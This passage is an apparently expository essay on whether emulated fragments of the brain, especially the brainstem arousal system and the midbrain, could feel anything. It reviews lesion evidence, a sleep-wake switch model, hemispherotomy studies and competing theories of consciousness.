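# Brainstem arousal and subcortical emotion circuits as welfare risks in brain emulation

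## Brain emulation in parts and the question of where feeling arises

Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a particular nervous system in a computer closely enough to yield the same behaviour or activity. The long-term aim is to emulate a whole brain, eventually a human one. Researchers work towards this in small pieces, so they face the question of which pieces, if any, could feel something when simulated alone long before anyone finishes a whole brain. Some neuroscientists think the most basic feelings arise in the brainstem, which joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain, and in nearby structures. Others think that in mammals all experience arises in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the cerebral hemispheres. They therefore disagree sharply about which simulated pieces could suffer.

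### Emulations and fragments

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew a distinction that the field still relies on. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, gives an example of emulation: software that reproduces all the functions of a Nintendo GameBoy inside a Windows PC. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

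Researchers tend to emulate parts of brains rather than whole ones for several practical reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain fine enough to trace its connections would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and that images of a human brain would fill at least two thousand times as much. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Recording the living brain is harder still, and no method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

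Builders also have to check a model against the original, which is easier with a small circuit whose inputs are known. Sandberg and Bostrom favoured the retina for this reason. Researchers already understand it fairly well, and its output could feed models of the next stages of vision. Their roadmap puts "partial emulations" ahead of even the simplest complete animal. These are fragments of a brain simulated without the rest, such as a retina, an invertebrate ganglion or a circuit in the primary visual cortex.

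A laboratory can emulate part of a brain without knowing what that part does for the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom stressed that researchers could know every component of a brain, and every rule by which the components interact, and still have no insight into how these produce consciousness. A laboratory could therefore unintentionally build a circuit capable of feeling.

An emulation can have experiences only if the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. Functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, implies that this is possible, but whether functionalism is true of feeling is disputed.

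### The brain from the bottom up

The spinal cord carries signals between body and brain and runs some reflexes by itself. Inside the skull it widens into the brainstem, which has three segments. The medulla, the lowest, keeps breathing and heartbeat going. The pons sits above it, and behind the pons is the cerebellum, a densely packed structure that tunes movement. The midbrain is at the top. Its roof contains the superior colliculus, a paired, layered structure that receives signals from the eyes and helps turn the gaze towards things. The periaqueductal gray (PAG), a column of cells deeper in the midbrain, surrounds a narrow canal of fluid and organises defence, pain control, vocal calls and other emotional behaviour. The reticular formation, a loose network of cells, runs through the core of the brainstem and plays a large part in keeping the brain awake.

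The hypothalamus and the thalamus sit just above the midbrain, and anatomists group them together as the diencephalon. The small hypothalamus regulates temperature, hunger, thirst and hormone release. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex and receives many signals back. The cerebral hemispheres enclose these structures. The cortex forms the hemispheres' surface, and the amygdala and the basal ganglia are among the structures deep inside them. In humans the cortex makes up around 75 percent of the brain's mass, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*. "Subcortical" means anything below the cortex, but in arguments about feeling it mainly refers to the brainstem, the hypothalamus and nearby structures.

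The brain's neurons are not distributed in proportion to its mass. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the cerebellum about 69 billion, which together make up nearly all the neurons in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the original's neurons, so a model of a human brain could meet their definition without including the brainstem.

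### Waking, responding and feeling

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This good or bad quality is called valence, and felt states that have it, such as pain, fear, hunger and pleasure, make up affect. An experience can in principle lack valence. The theorists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced experiential static, like that of an untuned television. Birch would not count such static as sentience unless it also felt good or bad to the animal.

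Affect can also occur separately from sensation. Pain usually has a location, such as a burnt finger or a bad tooth, and also feels very bad. Some people with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, describe a very bad feeling with no location, which clinicians call a feeling of impending doom.

Arousal is the brain-wide state that separates waking from deep sleep, coma and anaesthesia. Psychologists also use the word for how activated an emotion feels. In James Russell's chart of emotions, one axis runs from misery to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to high arousal, so alarm and gloom are both unpleasant but far apart on the arousal axis. The two uses are related, but a patient can be physiologically aroused and show no emotion.

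Birch retells the case of one such patient, Kate Bainbridge. At 26 she developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord, and for about five months she responded to nobody, though she still had cycles of sleep and waking. The staff presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, by keyboard, she described how frightening it had been to have her airway suctioned: "I tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain."

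Responses can also occur without feeling. A hand jerks back from a hot stove through a pathway that never reaches the brain. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well above chance what is there. One of them walked the length of a corridor, steering round obstacles he reported not seeing. Most researchers take this to be unconscious vision, though the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that it is severely degraded conscious vision. Feeling is harder to judge in a fragment than in a patient, because a fragment may have no simulated body and so no behaviour. If it does behave, the behaviour will not settle whether it feels.

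### Switching experience on, or being part of it

Nearly all neuroscientists agree that damage to certain parts of the brainstem abolishes consciousness, but they disagree about why. These parts may have an enabling role, meaning that they switch experience on, or a constitutive role, meaning that their activity is part of the experience itself. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, compares the enabling role to that of a computer's power cable, which is needed to run any program but does not itself run the program.

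Cortex-centred theories hold that the brainstem supports conscious experience without generating it, while subcortical theories hold that it helps generate experience. Birch suggests that on one subcortical theory the cortex is like a computer's graphics card, because it greatly enriches experience but some experience is possible without it. Destroying the brainstem cannot decide between the two kinds of theory, since experience would end on either. Cases in which the brainstem survives and the cortex does not are more informative.

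The theory with the graphics card comes from *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, a long 2007 review by the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. Merker uses "consciousness" to mean the condition that any experience presupposes, however simple, and it doesn't require self-awareness. He drew four diagrams of how cortex and brainstem might jointly produce it. All four have arrows running up from the brainstem to the cortex, which represent the enabling activation that a normal waking cortex needs. The diagrams differ in where the brain brings its signals together into a conscious state.

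In the "corticocentric" diagram, connections between cortical areas are enough for consciousness. A variant routes those connections through a relay below the cortex, perhaps the thalamus, but Merker still counts it as corticocentric because the cortex still does the integrating. In the "centrencephalic" diagram, the brainstem interacts with the cortex and is essential to consciousness itself. This diagram follows a proposal that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper made in the 1950s, though they denied that their upper brainstem system could function independently of the cortex. The remaining diagram shows a primary form of consciousness in the brainstem alone, which is how Merker interprets cases where the cortex is missing or destroyed. His own theory draws on the last two diagrams. He proposes that a system stretching from the roof of the midbrain to the base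 of the diencephalon integrates what the cortex supplies and keeps working if the cortex is gone.

If a simulation can have experiences at all, which partial brain emulations could have them depends on which diagram is correct. If links within the cortex suffice, a simulated cortex might be conscious once its builders supplied some substitute for the input it normally receives from below. If the thalamus is a necessary relay, they would also have to simulate a thalamus. On Penfield and Jasper's proposal, neither a cortex nor a brainstem would be enough alone. Only the brainstem-alone diagram allows experience in a simulated brainstem with nothing above it.

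### Birch's five positions

Merker's diagrams concern experience of any kind. Sentience also requires valence, and Birch sorts theories of it into five positions, ordered by how many animals would be sentient under each, from fewest to most.

- R1: Sentience requires neural mechanisms that only primates have, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that expanded greatly in the primate lineage. Edmund Rolls, who ties experience to a complex, sentence-like form of higher-order thought, is the clearest case. Joseph LeDoux has at times seemed sympathetic, but now asks for this region only in the most demanding kinds of consciousness.
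- R2: Sentience requires mechanisms that only the mammalian neocortex has (the neocortex is the layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cortex). Friedrich Beck and John Eccles, and more recently Jaan Aru and colleagues, point to special properties of the large pyramidal neurons in its fifth layer.
- R3: Mammals need the neocortex, but other animals can be sentient through structures that do the same job, such as the pallium of birds. Here Birch places Stanislas Dehaene's global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, along with the theories of Hakwan Lau and Victor Lamme.
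- R4: Even mammals do not need the neocortex. Subcortical mechanisms centred on the midbrain suffice for at least a minimal form of sentience, which invertebrates lack.
- R5: The midbrain suffices for a minimal form, and so do mechanisms in other kinds of brain that do the same job, such as the central complex of insects. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, Ginsburg and Jablonka, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, and Michael Tye defend versions of this.

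The midbrain theories of Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms fit R4 and R5 equally well. Antonio Damasio's theory, which stresses the midbrain together with some regions of cortex, falls roughly between R3 and R4.

Birch argues that all five positions have enough evidence behind them to count in practical decisions, and that views outside the range do not, such as the view that sentience needs language or that a spinal cord could have it without a brainstem. Birch (2025) put the framework to other scholars for comment in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, and some dispute it. Farhan Lakhany objects that it cannot both stay neutral and guide action, because Birch accepts as reasonable the view that every living thing is conscious but then sets criteria for practical concern that plants and single cells fail. The objection has some force against the outer boundary, but the boundary that matters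 for fragments of a mammal's brain is the one between R3 and R4, where the cortex stops being necessary. R3 and R5 also allow one kind of living brain to stand in for another, but neither extends this to computer models, which would require functionalism.

### A small simulation against a large one

Cortex-centred views still dominate the field. The philosopher Matthias Michel told Scientific American that even the experience of a dim light would require something like a cortex. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also leans towards a cortex-centred view, but he thinks the evidence does not fully support either side. He would not be very surprised if some basic forms of consciousness turned out to be entirely subcortical.

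The size of a simulation is a poor guide to whether it could suffer. The cerebellum has over four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from problems with movement. Merker holds that consciousness depends on specific arrangements of circuits rather than on reaching a certain size or complexity. Birch warns that an emulated animal brain could be sentient without doing anything that looks intelligent.

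Suppose that one laboratory simulates a large sheet of visual cortex with nothing beneath it, and another simulates the midbrain and hypothalamus of a mouse. If functionalism and either R4 or R5 are right, the mouse fragment might be able to suffer while the sheet of cortex feels nothing. If one of the cortex-centred positions is right, the mouse fragment feels nothing, but the sheet of cortex is not obviously a greater welfare concern. It lacks arousal input from the brainstem, and even if its builders supplied a substitute, it might have visual experiences without anything feeling good or bad.

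Birch noticed a similar reversal with brain organoids, small clusters of neural tissue that biologists grow from stem cells. Midbrain theorists take the risk of suffering most seriously in debates about fish and insects, but they have no grounds for concern about an organoid made only of cortical tissue, while cortex-centred theorists have some. Emulating a brain in parts brings both situations into the same laboratory and raises the question of whether a small subcortical model deserves more care than a vast cortical one.

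## How the brainstem keeps the brain awake

Small groups of cells in the pons, midbrain and hypothalamus keep the rest of the brain awake. Their long, branching fibres reach most of the brain and release transmitters that keep the cortex in its waking mode. Neurologists call these cells and their pathways the ascending arousal system. The system is attractive to simulate because its main effect, the difference between waking and sleep, is easy to check against a living animal. Simple models of it already exist. Whether such a model could matter morally depends on what arousal contributes to experience.

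### From the cell groups to the cortex

In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer found that damage around the junction of the pons and midbrain leaves an animal comatose. He attributed this to the loss of sensory signals. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun passed weak currents through the reticular formation of anaesthetised cats while recording the electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage that many brain cells produce together. Large, slow waves gave way to the small, fast waves of an alert animal. They had stimulated the core of the brainstem, not the pathways for touch or hearing, so losing sensory signals could not fully explain the coma. Toker and Monti (2025), in *Different diseases, same circuits*, trace the modern understanding of coma to these experiments and add that destroying the region Moruzzi and Magoun stimulated causes coma.

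Researchers now divide the system by the transmitter that each group of cells releases.

| Cell group | Location | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Locus coeruleus | Upper pons | Noradrenaline |
| Laterodorsal and pedunculopontine tegmental nuclei | Upper pons and lower midbrain | Acetylcholine |
| Parabrachial nucleus | Upper pons | Glutamate |
| Dorsal and median raphe nuclei | Midbrain and upper pons | Serotonin |
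| Ventral tegmental area | Midbrain | Dopamine |
| Tuberomammillary nucleus | Hypothalamus | Histamine |
| Orexin cells | Hypothalamus | Orexin |

The noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine cells fire steadily during waking, slow in deep sleep and almost stop firing in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the most vivid dreams occur. But the brainstem's acetylcholine cells become active again in REM sleep. Orexin excites the other groups and steadies the waking state. People who lose their orexin cells develop narcolepsy and fall asleep abruptly during the day.

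The fibres reach the cortex by two main routes. One runs through the thalamus, especially the intralaminar nuclei near its centre, which send fibres widely across the cortex. In *The Ascending Reticular Activating System from Pontine Reticular Formation to the Thalamus*, Yeo, Chang and Jang (2013) reconstructed the lower part of this route in 26 healthy people, using scans of water movement along nerve fibres to infer their course. The other route passes below the thalamus, through the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain. The basal forebrain lies under the front of the hemispheres, and its cells release acetylcholine into the cortex. Some brainstem cells also send fibres directly to the cortex.

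During waking, these transmitters hold cortical cells close to the voltage at which they fire. When transmitter levels fall, the cells move away from that voltage and begin to alternate, roughly once a second, between firing and silence. Large populations do this together, which produces the slow waves of deep sleep. The anaesthetic propofol has a similar effect. *Windows to Consciousness* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings from human cortex in which Lewis and colleagues found that, under propofol, single neurons fired only within brief windows of each slow wave. The waves in distant areas also fell out of step with each other, which disrupted communication between those areas. The cortex can therefore still be active during unconsciousness, but periods of silence repeatedly interrupt its activity.

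### Where damage causes coma

Strokes provide the best human evidence on which parts of the brainstem matter for wakefulness. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) mapped the damage in 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had been in a coma. The important region was the tegmentum, the central part of the brainstem, which contains the reticular formation. Among the 38 patients without coma, the stroke missed the tegmentum in 29 and caused only very small, one-sided damage to it in the other nine. Seven of the nine patients with coma had damage on both sides. Four had damage in the pons alone, and five in the upper pons and midbrain.

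The comatose patients' lesions overlapped most around the locus coeruleus, the parabrachial nucleus, the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus and the upper raphe nuclei. Four of these patients developed a fatal fever without infection, so the cells that keep the brain awake evidently lie close to pathways that regulate the body. A stroke destroys both the cells in an area and the fibres passing through it, so lesion maps cannot show which of these nuclei is responsible, or whether the cut fibres between them matter as much.

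*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not and found one small site linked to coma, towards the back and side of the upper pontine tegmentum. Ten of the 12 coma lesions touched this site, but only one of the 24 others did, according to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*. In scans of healthy people, activity at the site rose and fell with activity in two cortical areas, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate. The link between those two areas was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness.

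The role of the thalamus is less clear. *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke* covers 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose, and its statistical models suggest that combined damage to the brainstem and thalamus is both necessary and sufficient for coma. That fits poorly with Parvizi and Damasio's patients whose lesions lay in the pons. A Finnish hospital study, *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, identified nine patients with coma or stupor after a stroke involving the thalamus. Five recovered after treatment inside the blocked vessels. In the four who did not, the damage extended into the brainstem. Toker and Monti cite brain scans suggesting that thalamic strokes can cause coma even when they spare the midbrain. Thalamic damage can probably abolish arousal temporarily, but the evidence that it does so permanently without brainstem damage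 is weak.

For cortical damage, by contrast, *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (Snider, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) found no single site that accounted for loss of consciousness. The study covered people with cortical lesions, of whom 16 had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. The lesions that caused loss of consciousness tended to lie in areas whose activity falls when activity in the back of the brainstem rises. A cortex-centred theorist can accept all of this, since experience might depend on a large stretch of cortex that no ordinary lesion destroys completely.

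*Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections that sustain wakefulness in human consciousness* (Edlow, Olchanyi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed map of the pathways. The team scanned three brains from people who had died without neurological disease, stained sections of the same tissue to locate the cell groups, and traced the likely fibre tracts between them. The resulting network has nodes in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain. It also connects to the default-mode network, a set of cortical areas active when people daydream or think about themselves. High-resolution scans of living people identified the ventral tegmental area, long studied for its role in motivation, as a hub between the two networks. The team has begun a trial to test whether stimulating this hub can rouse people in coma after head injury, according to NIH's *Researchers Map Neural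 Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain* (2024). The sample is small, and as PsyPost's *Mapping human consciousness* notes, the scans are too coarse to follow single fibres, so the map shows probable connections.

No single nucleus keeps the brain awake. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, a 2025 review, attributes coma to combined damage to several groups of cells. It also describes an experiment in which researchers blocked the blood supply to part of the tegmentum in animals. As the animals came out of coma, the surviving arousal cells strengthened their links with other subcortical structures. A laboratory therefore can't assume that leaving one nucleus out of a brainstem emulation removes arousal.

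### The sleep-wake switch in equations

Some models reduce the system to two populations of cells. Clifford Saper, Thomas Scammell and Jun Lu proposed that waking and sleep are both stable because wake-promoting and sleep-promoting cells inhibit each other. Andrew Phillips and Peter Robinson expressed this idea in equations in 2007. Their wake population, m, combines the monoamine groups, which release noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine among other transmitters. Their sleep population, v, represents the ventrolateral preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus, which inhibits those groups during sleep.

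The first equation converts the average voltage of a population into its firing rate:

$$Q_j = \frac{Q_{max}}{1 + \exp[-(V_j - \theta)/\sigma]}$$

Two more describe how the voltages change:

$$\tau_v \frac{dV_v}{dt} = -V_v + \nu_{vm} Q_m + D_v$$

$$\tau_m \frac{dV_m}{dt} = -V_m + \nu_{mv} Q_v + D_m$$

The drive towards sleep comes from tiredness and the body clock:

$$D_v = \nu_{vh} H + \nu_{vc} C, \qquad \chi \frac{dH}{dt} = -H + \mu Q_m$$

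The symbols have these meanings:

- $V_j$ is the average voltage of population $j$ relative to rest, and $Q_j$ is its average firing rate, where $j$ is either v or m.
- $Q_{max}$ is the highest possible firing rate, $\theta$ is the average firing threshold, and $\sigma$ sets how gradually firing rises around that threshold.
- $\tau_v$ and $\tau_m$ set how quickly each population responds.
- $\nu_{vm}$ is the strength of the wake cells' effect on the sleep cells, and $\nu_{mv}$ the strength of the reverse effect. Both are negative, because each population inhibits the other.
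- $D_v$ and $D_m$ are outside drives to the two populations. $D_m$ includes a roughly constant push from orexin and acetylcholine cells.
- $H$ is sleep pressure. It builds up while the wake cells fire and decays when they stop, at a pace set by $\chi$, and $\mu$ sets how high it can climb.
- $C$ is the daily rhythm of the body clock.
- $\nu_{vh}$ is positive, so sleep pressure promotes sleep. $\nu_{vc}$ is negative, so the clock opposes sleep by day.

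*Personalized Office Lighting for Circadian Health and Improved Sleep* gives typical values of 100 spikes per second for $Q_{max}$, 10 millivolts for $\theta$ and 3 millivolts for $\sigma$. With these values, a population fires about three times a second at its resting voltage and about once every eight seconds when held 10 millivolts below rest, so a modest drop in voltage nearly silences either side.

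Suppose it is evening and the model is awake. The wake cells are firing, so the term $\nu_{vm} Q_m$ keeps the sleep cells' voltage low. Sleep pressure has risen since morning and the clock's opposition to sleep is now weakening, so $D_v$ grows until the sleep cells begin to fire. Their firing lowers $V_m$, which slows the wake cells. The sleep cells are then less inhibited, so they fire faster and slow the wake cells further. This continues until the sleep cells are active and the wake cells are almost silent. During the night, sleep pressure falls and the clock begins to oppose sleep again, until the same loop runs in reverse and the model wakes.

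Once the model is asleep, the sleep cells inhibit the wake cells, so the model wakes only when $D_v$ falls well below the level at which sleep began. This gap stops small fluctuations from switching the model back and forth between sleep and waking. A sudden noise can be represented as a brief rise in $D_m$, which may wake the model early. *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics* points out that without the daily changes in $D_v$, the model would stay in one state forever.

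The model predicts the timing of human sleep well enough for practical use. *A Neurophysiological Approach for Evaluating Noise-Induced Sleep Disturbance* applies a version of it to noise at night, and *Adaptation to Shift Work* applies one to work rosters. If the model had arousal in a morally important sense, ordinary computers would already have produced that arousal over many simulated nights.

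There are good reasons to think it doesn't. Arousal is a state of a whole brain, and this model leaves out the rest of the brain that the wake cells would arouse. Their firing affects only the sleep cells and the variable $H$. *Mammalian Sleep Dynamics* also holds the orexin and acetylcholine input constant to smooth out the alternation between REM and other sleep, so the model has no variable that separates a vivid dream from hours without experience.

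The organisation that the model shares with the real switch is very simple. A computer's memory contains huge numbers of electronic latches in which two components each switch the other off, and few people would attribute arousal to them. This weakens the argument a functionalist might make that the model preserves what matters about the real switch. The model also shows that sleep-wake cycles alone are poor evidence of feeling in software. This matters for Birch's "brainstem rule" for organoids, which relies partly on such cycles.

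The model could matter more as part of a larger simulation. A builder could feed the wake cells' firing rate into a detailed simulation of the thalamus and cortex to move the cortex from slow waves to waking activity. On a cortex-centred theory of consciousness, that small addition might make experience possible in the larger simulation.

### What living cortex does when cut off

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy, shows what human cortex does without its usual input. Surgeons disconnect the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The other hemisphere remains connected to the body, and patients can recover well. The isolated cortex receives no signals from the senses, except smell in some cases, and cannot control behaviour.

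Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed EEGs recorded from ten awake children before surgery and 7 to 35 months afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow to fast frequencies. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

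In all ten children, the exponent of the isolated cortex fell after surgery and slow waves grew stronger. Although the patients were awake, the isolated cortex had values between those recorded from 44 healthy children in the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten values lay outside the healthy waking range. The opposite hemisphere still looked awake, even though the operation had also cut its links with the isolated cortex. Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex slowed down mainly because it had lost input from below the cortex, not because it had lost connections with other cortex.

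However, the operation also cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and basal ganglia, so it doesn't isolate the brainstem's role. The recordings show the effect of losing the thalamus. The isolated cortex produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep. Activity in the diseased cortex had also been somewhat slow before the operation. Still, slabs of animal cortex and slices kept alive in a dish produce similar slow waves, which supports the view that cortical circuits generate them by default when isolated.

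A faithful emulation of isolated cortex should therefore produce slow waves too. If a simulated cortex shows waking activity instead, either its builders have replaced the missing input or the simulation does not match the biology.

### Islands of awareness

The philosopher Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and the neurophysiologist Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether an isolated piece of brain could be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nothing outside it can influence or detect. In a CIFAR interview, *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020), Bayne said that two leading theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, could both allow such islands. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts act as a unified whole.

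Brain scans at first made islands of awareness look more plausible. A 2020 study of two patients found organised networks in the isolated hemisphere, and a classifier matched their pattern most closely to that of people in a minimally conscious state. For *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026), Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned 26 patients, eight of whom had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In those eight hemispheres, activity across the default-mode network still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people. But the network's opposition to other areas, in which one group quietens as the other becomes active, was significantly weaker, as it also is when people lose consciousness.

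Bauer and colleagues regard an active default-mode network as necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. Colombo and colleagues doubt that it is even necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while experience remains vivid. The network can also persist through deep sleep and general anaesthesia. The EEG is better evidence here because the scans measure only changes in blood flow. The balance between slow and fast activity in sleepers' EEG also helps to predict whether they will report a dream when woken.

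Slow waves on an EEG don't prove that someone is unconscious either. In one large survey, people reported no experience in about 70 percent of cases of the deepest non-REM sleep and some experience in the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be conscious while slow waves dominate their EEG. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Massimini said that inferring unconsciousness from slow waves is "not watertight".

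Large, steep slow waves that probably reflect arousing input from the brainstem and thalamus tend to accompany dream reports, while small, shallow ones that arise within the cortex tend to accompany reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated hemispheres look more like the shallow kind, but there were too few electrodes to be sure. Stimulating the isolated cortex magnetically and measuring how complex its response is would be a stronger test. On present evidence, the hemispheres probably have little or no experience.

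### What arousal contributes

The simplest reading of these findings is that arousal is only a power supply, as in Birch's comparison with a power cable. This reading explains why a small lesion in the pons can end consciousness and why isolated cortex produces slow waves. It also fits most medical practice. Toker and Monti describe a widely used framework that separates the level of consciousness, which the brainstem mainly regulates, from its content, which depends on the cortex and subcortical structures working together.

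The best support for this reading comes from patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They open their eyes and go through cycles of arousal but show no sign of awareness. If waking were enough for experience, all of them would be conscious. Toker and Monti report that the misdiagnosis rate may reach 40 percent without a standardised assessment, and that about a quarter of unresponsive patients show signs of hidden awareness in brain recordings. Some of these patients are therefore probably conscious, but nothing indicates that all are.

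On another reading, arousal is part of the experience. Alarm and gloom differ partly in arousal, and the arousal cells release changing mixtures of several transmitters rather than one uniform signal. Mark Solms goes further and identifies arousal with affect itself. But a signal can shape an experience without being part of it, as a dimmer switch changes the light in a room without being part of the light. The noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine cells also almost stop firing in REM sleep, when people have some of their most vivid and frightening dreams. Steady firing in those cells therefore can't be an ingredient of every experience, though activity in the acetylcholine or dopamine cells still could be.

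A builder might replace the simulated brainstem with an artificial signal. If arousal only enables the cortex to work, a constant signal that keeps the cortex in its waking mode should be enough. But if arousal is part of experience, that signal might remove some or all of the feeling while the cortex keeps working normally, and recordings from the cortex might not show the loss.

The philosophers Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, treat arousal as a basic kind of consciousness. In their ALARM theory, they define "basic arousal" as sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic affective states without focused attention, so the term covers much more than being awake. They distinguish it from "general alertness", the everyday state in which an animal can direct its attention. They consider awareness of oneself or others as having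 a mind to be a special case of general alertness. They think basic arousal evolved as an alarm, because slow adjustments such as sweating are enough for gradual changes in the body, but sudden heat or a lack of air requires one signal to override everything else.

Newen and Montemayor hold that the upper brainstem and thalamus can produce basic arousal without the cortex, but that general alertness needs the cortex. They disagree with the more radical view they attribute to Merker, that consciousness never depends on the cortex. They also argue that global workspace theory, integrated information theory and higher-order theories (which hold that a state is conscious when the brain represents or monitors it) explain at most general alertness.

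Newen and Montemayor base part of their case on children and animals without a cortex. Their newer evidence is an experiment in which Redinbaugh and colleagues electrically stimulated the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus in anaesthetised macaques. The animals woke and responded to painful and other stimuli, but according to Newen and Montemayor they could not do tasks that demand focused attention. When the current stopped, they lost consciousness again. This supports a distinction between a basic waking state and full alertness, but it doesn't support the claim that the basic state is independent of the cortex, because the monkeys still had a cortex and the stimulated nucleus projects to it.

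An alarm could also work without feeling, as the hot-stove reflex does. Newen and Montemayor reply that lasting pain does things a reflex can't. It keeps the hand away from the stove, makes the animal protect the injury while it heals, responds to new kinds of danger and lets the animal learn from a single event. These are good reasons for an animal to have a lasting, general signal of bodily harm, but they don't show that the signal must be felt, since an engineer could give a robot a damage signal with the same effects.

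Even if the ALARM theory is right, the two-population sleep switch doesn't have basic arousal. It tracks one bodily need, sleep, but only through the kind of slow adjustment that Newen and Montemayor contrast with an alarm. A fragment with basic arousal would need circuits that detect a sudden threat to the body and take over behaviour until the threat passes. Of the arousal groups, the parabrachial nucleus comes closest, because it also relays pain signals and helps to wake a sleeper who is short of air. Other circuits in the midbrain and hypothalamus are needed to select what the body then does.

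## How the midbrain selects what to do

An animal that runs short of air has to decide at once whether to stop feeding, which way to turn and whether to run. Merker thinks the upper brainstem brings together everything that bears on such decisions, and that consciousness consists in the way it does so.

### Surgery on awake patients

The theory starts from the work of Penfield and Jasper, who treated severe epilepsy by removing the part of the cortex where seizures began. They used only local anaesthetic, so the patient was awake. They stimulated the exposed cortex to find areas they had to spare, then kept talking to the patient while they removed the diseased tissue. Their 1954 book draws on 750 such operations. Merker reports that even very large removals never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Penfield and Jasper noted that losing a whole hemisphere deprives people of certain abilities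 and kinds of information, but not of consciousness.

Every patient kept a large part of the cortex, so the operations do not show that people can do without it altogether. Adults with massive damage to both hemispheres usually enter a vegetative state. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem circuits that normally receive input from the cortex, so these cases cannot show which loss causes the vegetative state.

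Penfield and Jasper found more specific evidence in seizures. Their stimulation sometimes set off seizures by accident, and over the years they saw every kind except the full pattern of an absence seizure. In an absence seizure, a person stares blankly for a few seconds, sometimes continuing automatically with what they were doing, and then resumes with no memory of the gap. The EEG shows spikes and waves about three times a second, which begin in both hemispheres at once. Jasper could produce this pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus. Penfield and Jasper inferred that absence seizures start in a central system below the cortex, and that this system supplies the key mechanism of consciousness. Later research has qualified their account, though Merker considers it well established that the upper brainstem is involved. Even so, a disturbance that starts there could abolish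 consciousness by disrupting the cortex.

Penfield and Jasper described their system as anatomically below the cortex but above it in control. When pain or hunger defeats someone's resolve, for example, a cruder mechanism has overridden a more sophisticated one. Merker argues from anatomy that the cells that drive the muscles all lie in the midbrain or below, so whatever the cortex contributes to behaviour must pass through the narrow junction between the midbrain and the diencephalon. He thinks the brain reduces the many processes running in the cortex to one act at a time around this bottleneck. However, some fibres from the motor cortex run straight through the junction to the spinal cord. Merker points out that these fibres are only one of many inputs to the cells they reach, so the motor cortex never controls those cells alone. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the final decision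 happens in the midbrain.

### Three choices that depend on each other

To decide what to do next, an animal must choose which need to serve, which object to approach or avoid, and which movement to make. Merker calls the links between these choices the "selection triangle". For example, a thirsty, slightly hungry rat might be running towards a crumb just ahead, with water behind it. Its thirst is stronger than its hunger, but eating first may take less time and energy than turning back for the water. If a cat appears beside the crumb, the best choice changes.

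A brain could make the three choices separately, but it would choose better if each could influence the others. This is difficult because information about needs, places and movements reaches the brain in very different forms. Merker proposes that the midbrain brings all three kinds of information into a single spatial frame.

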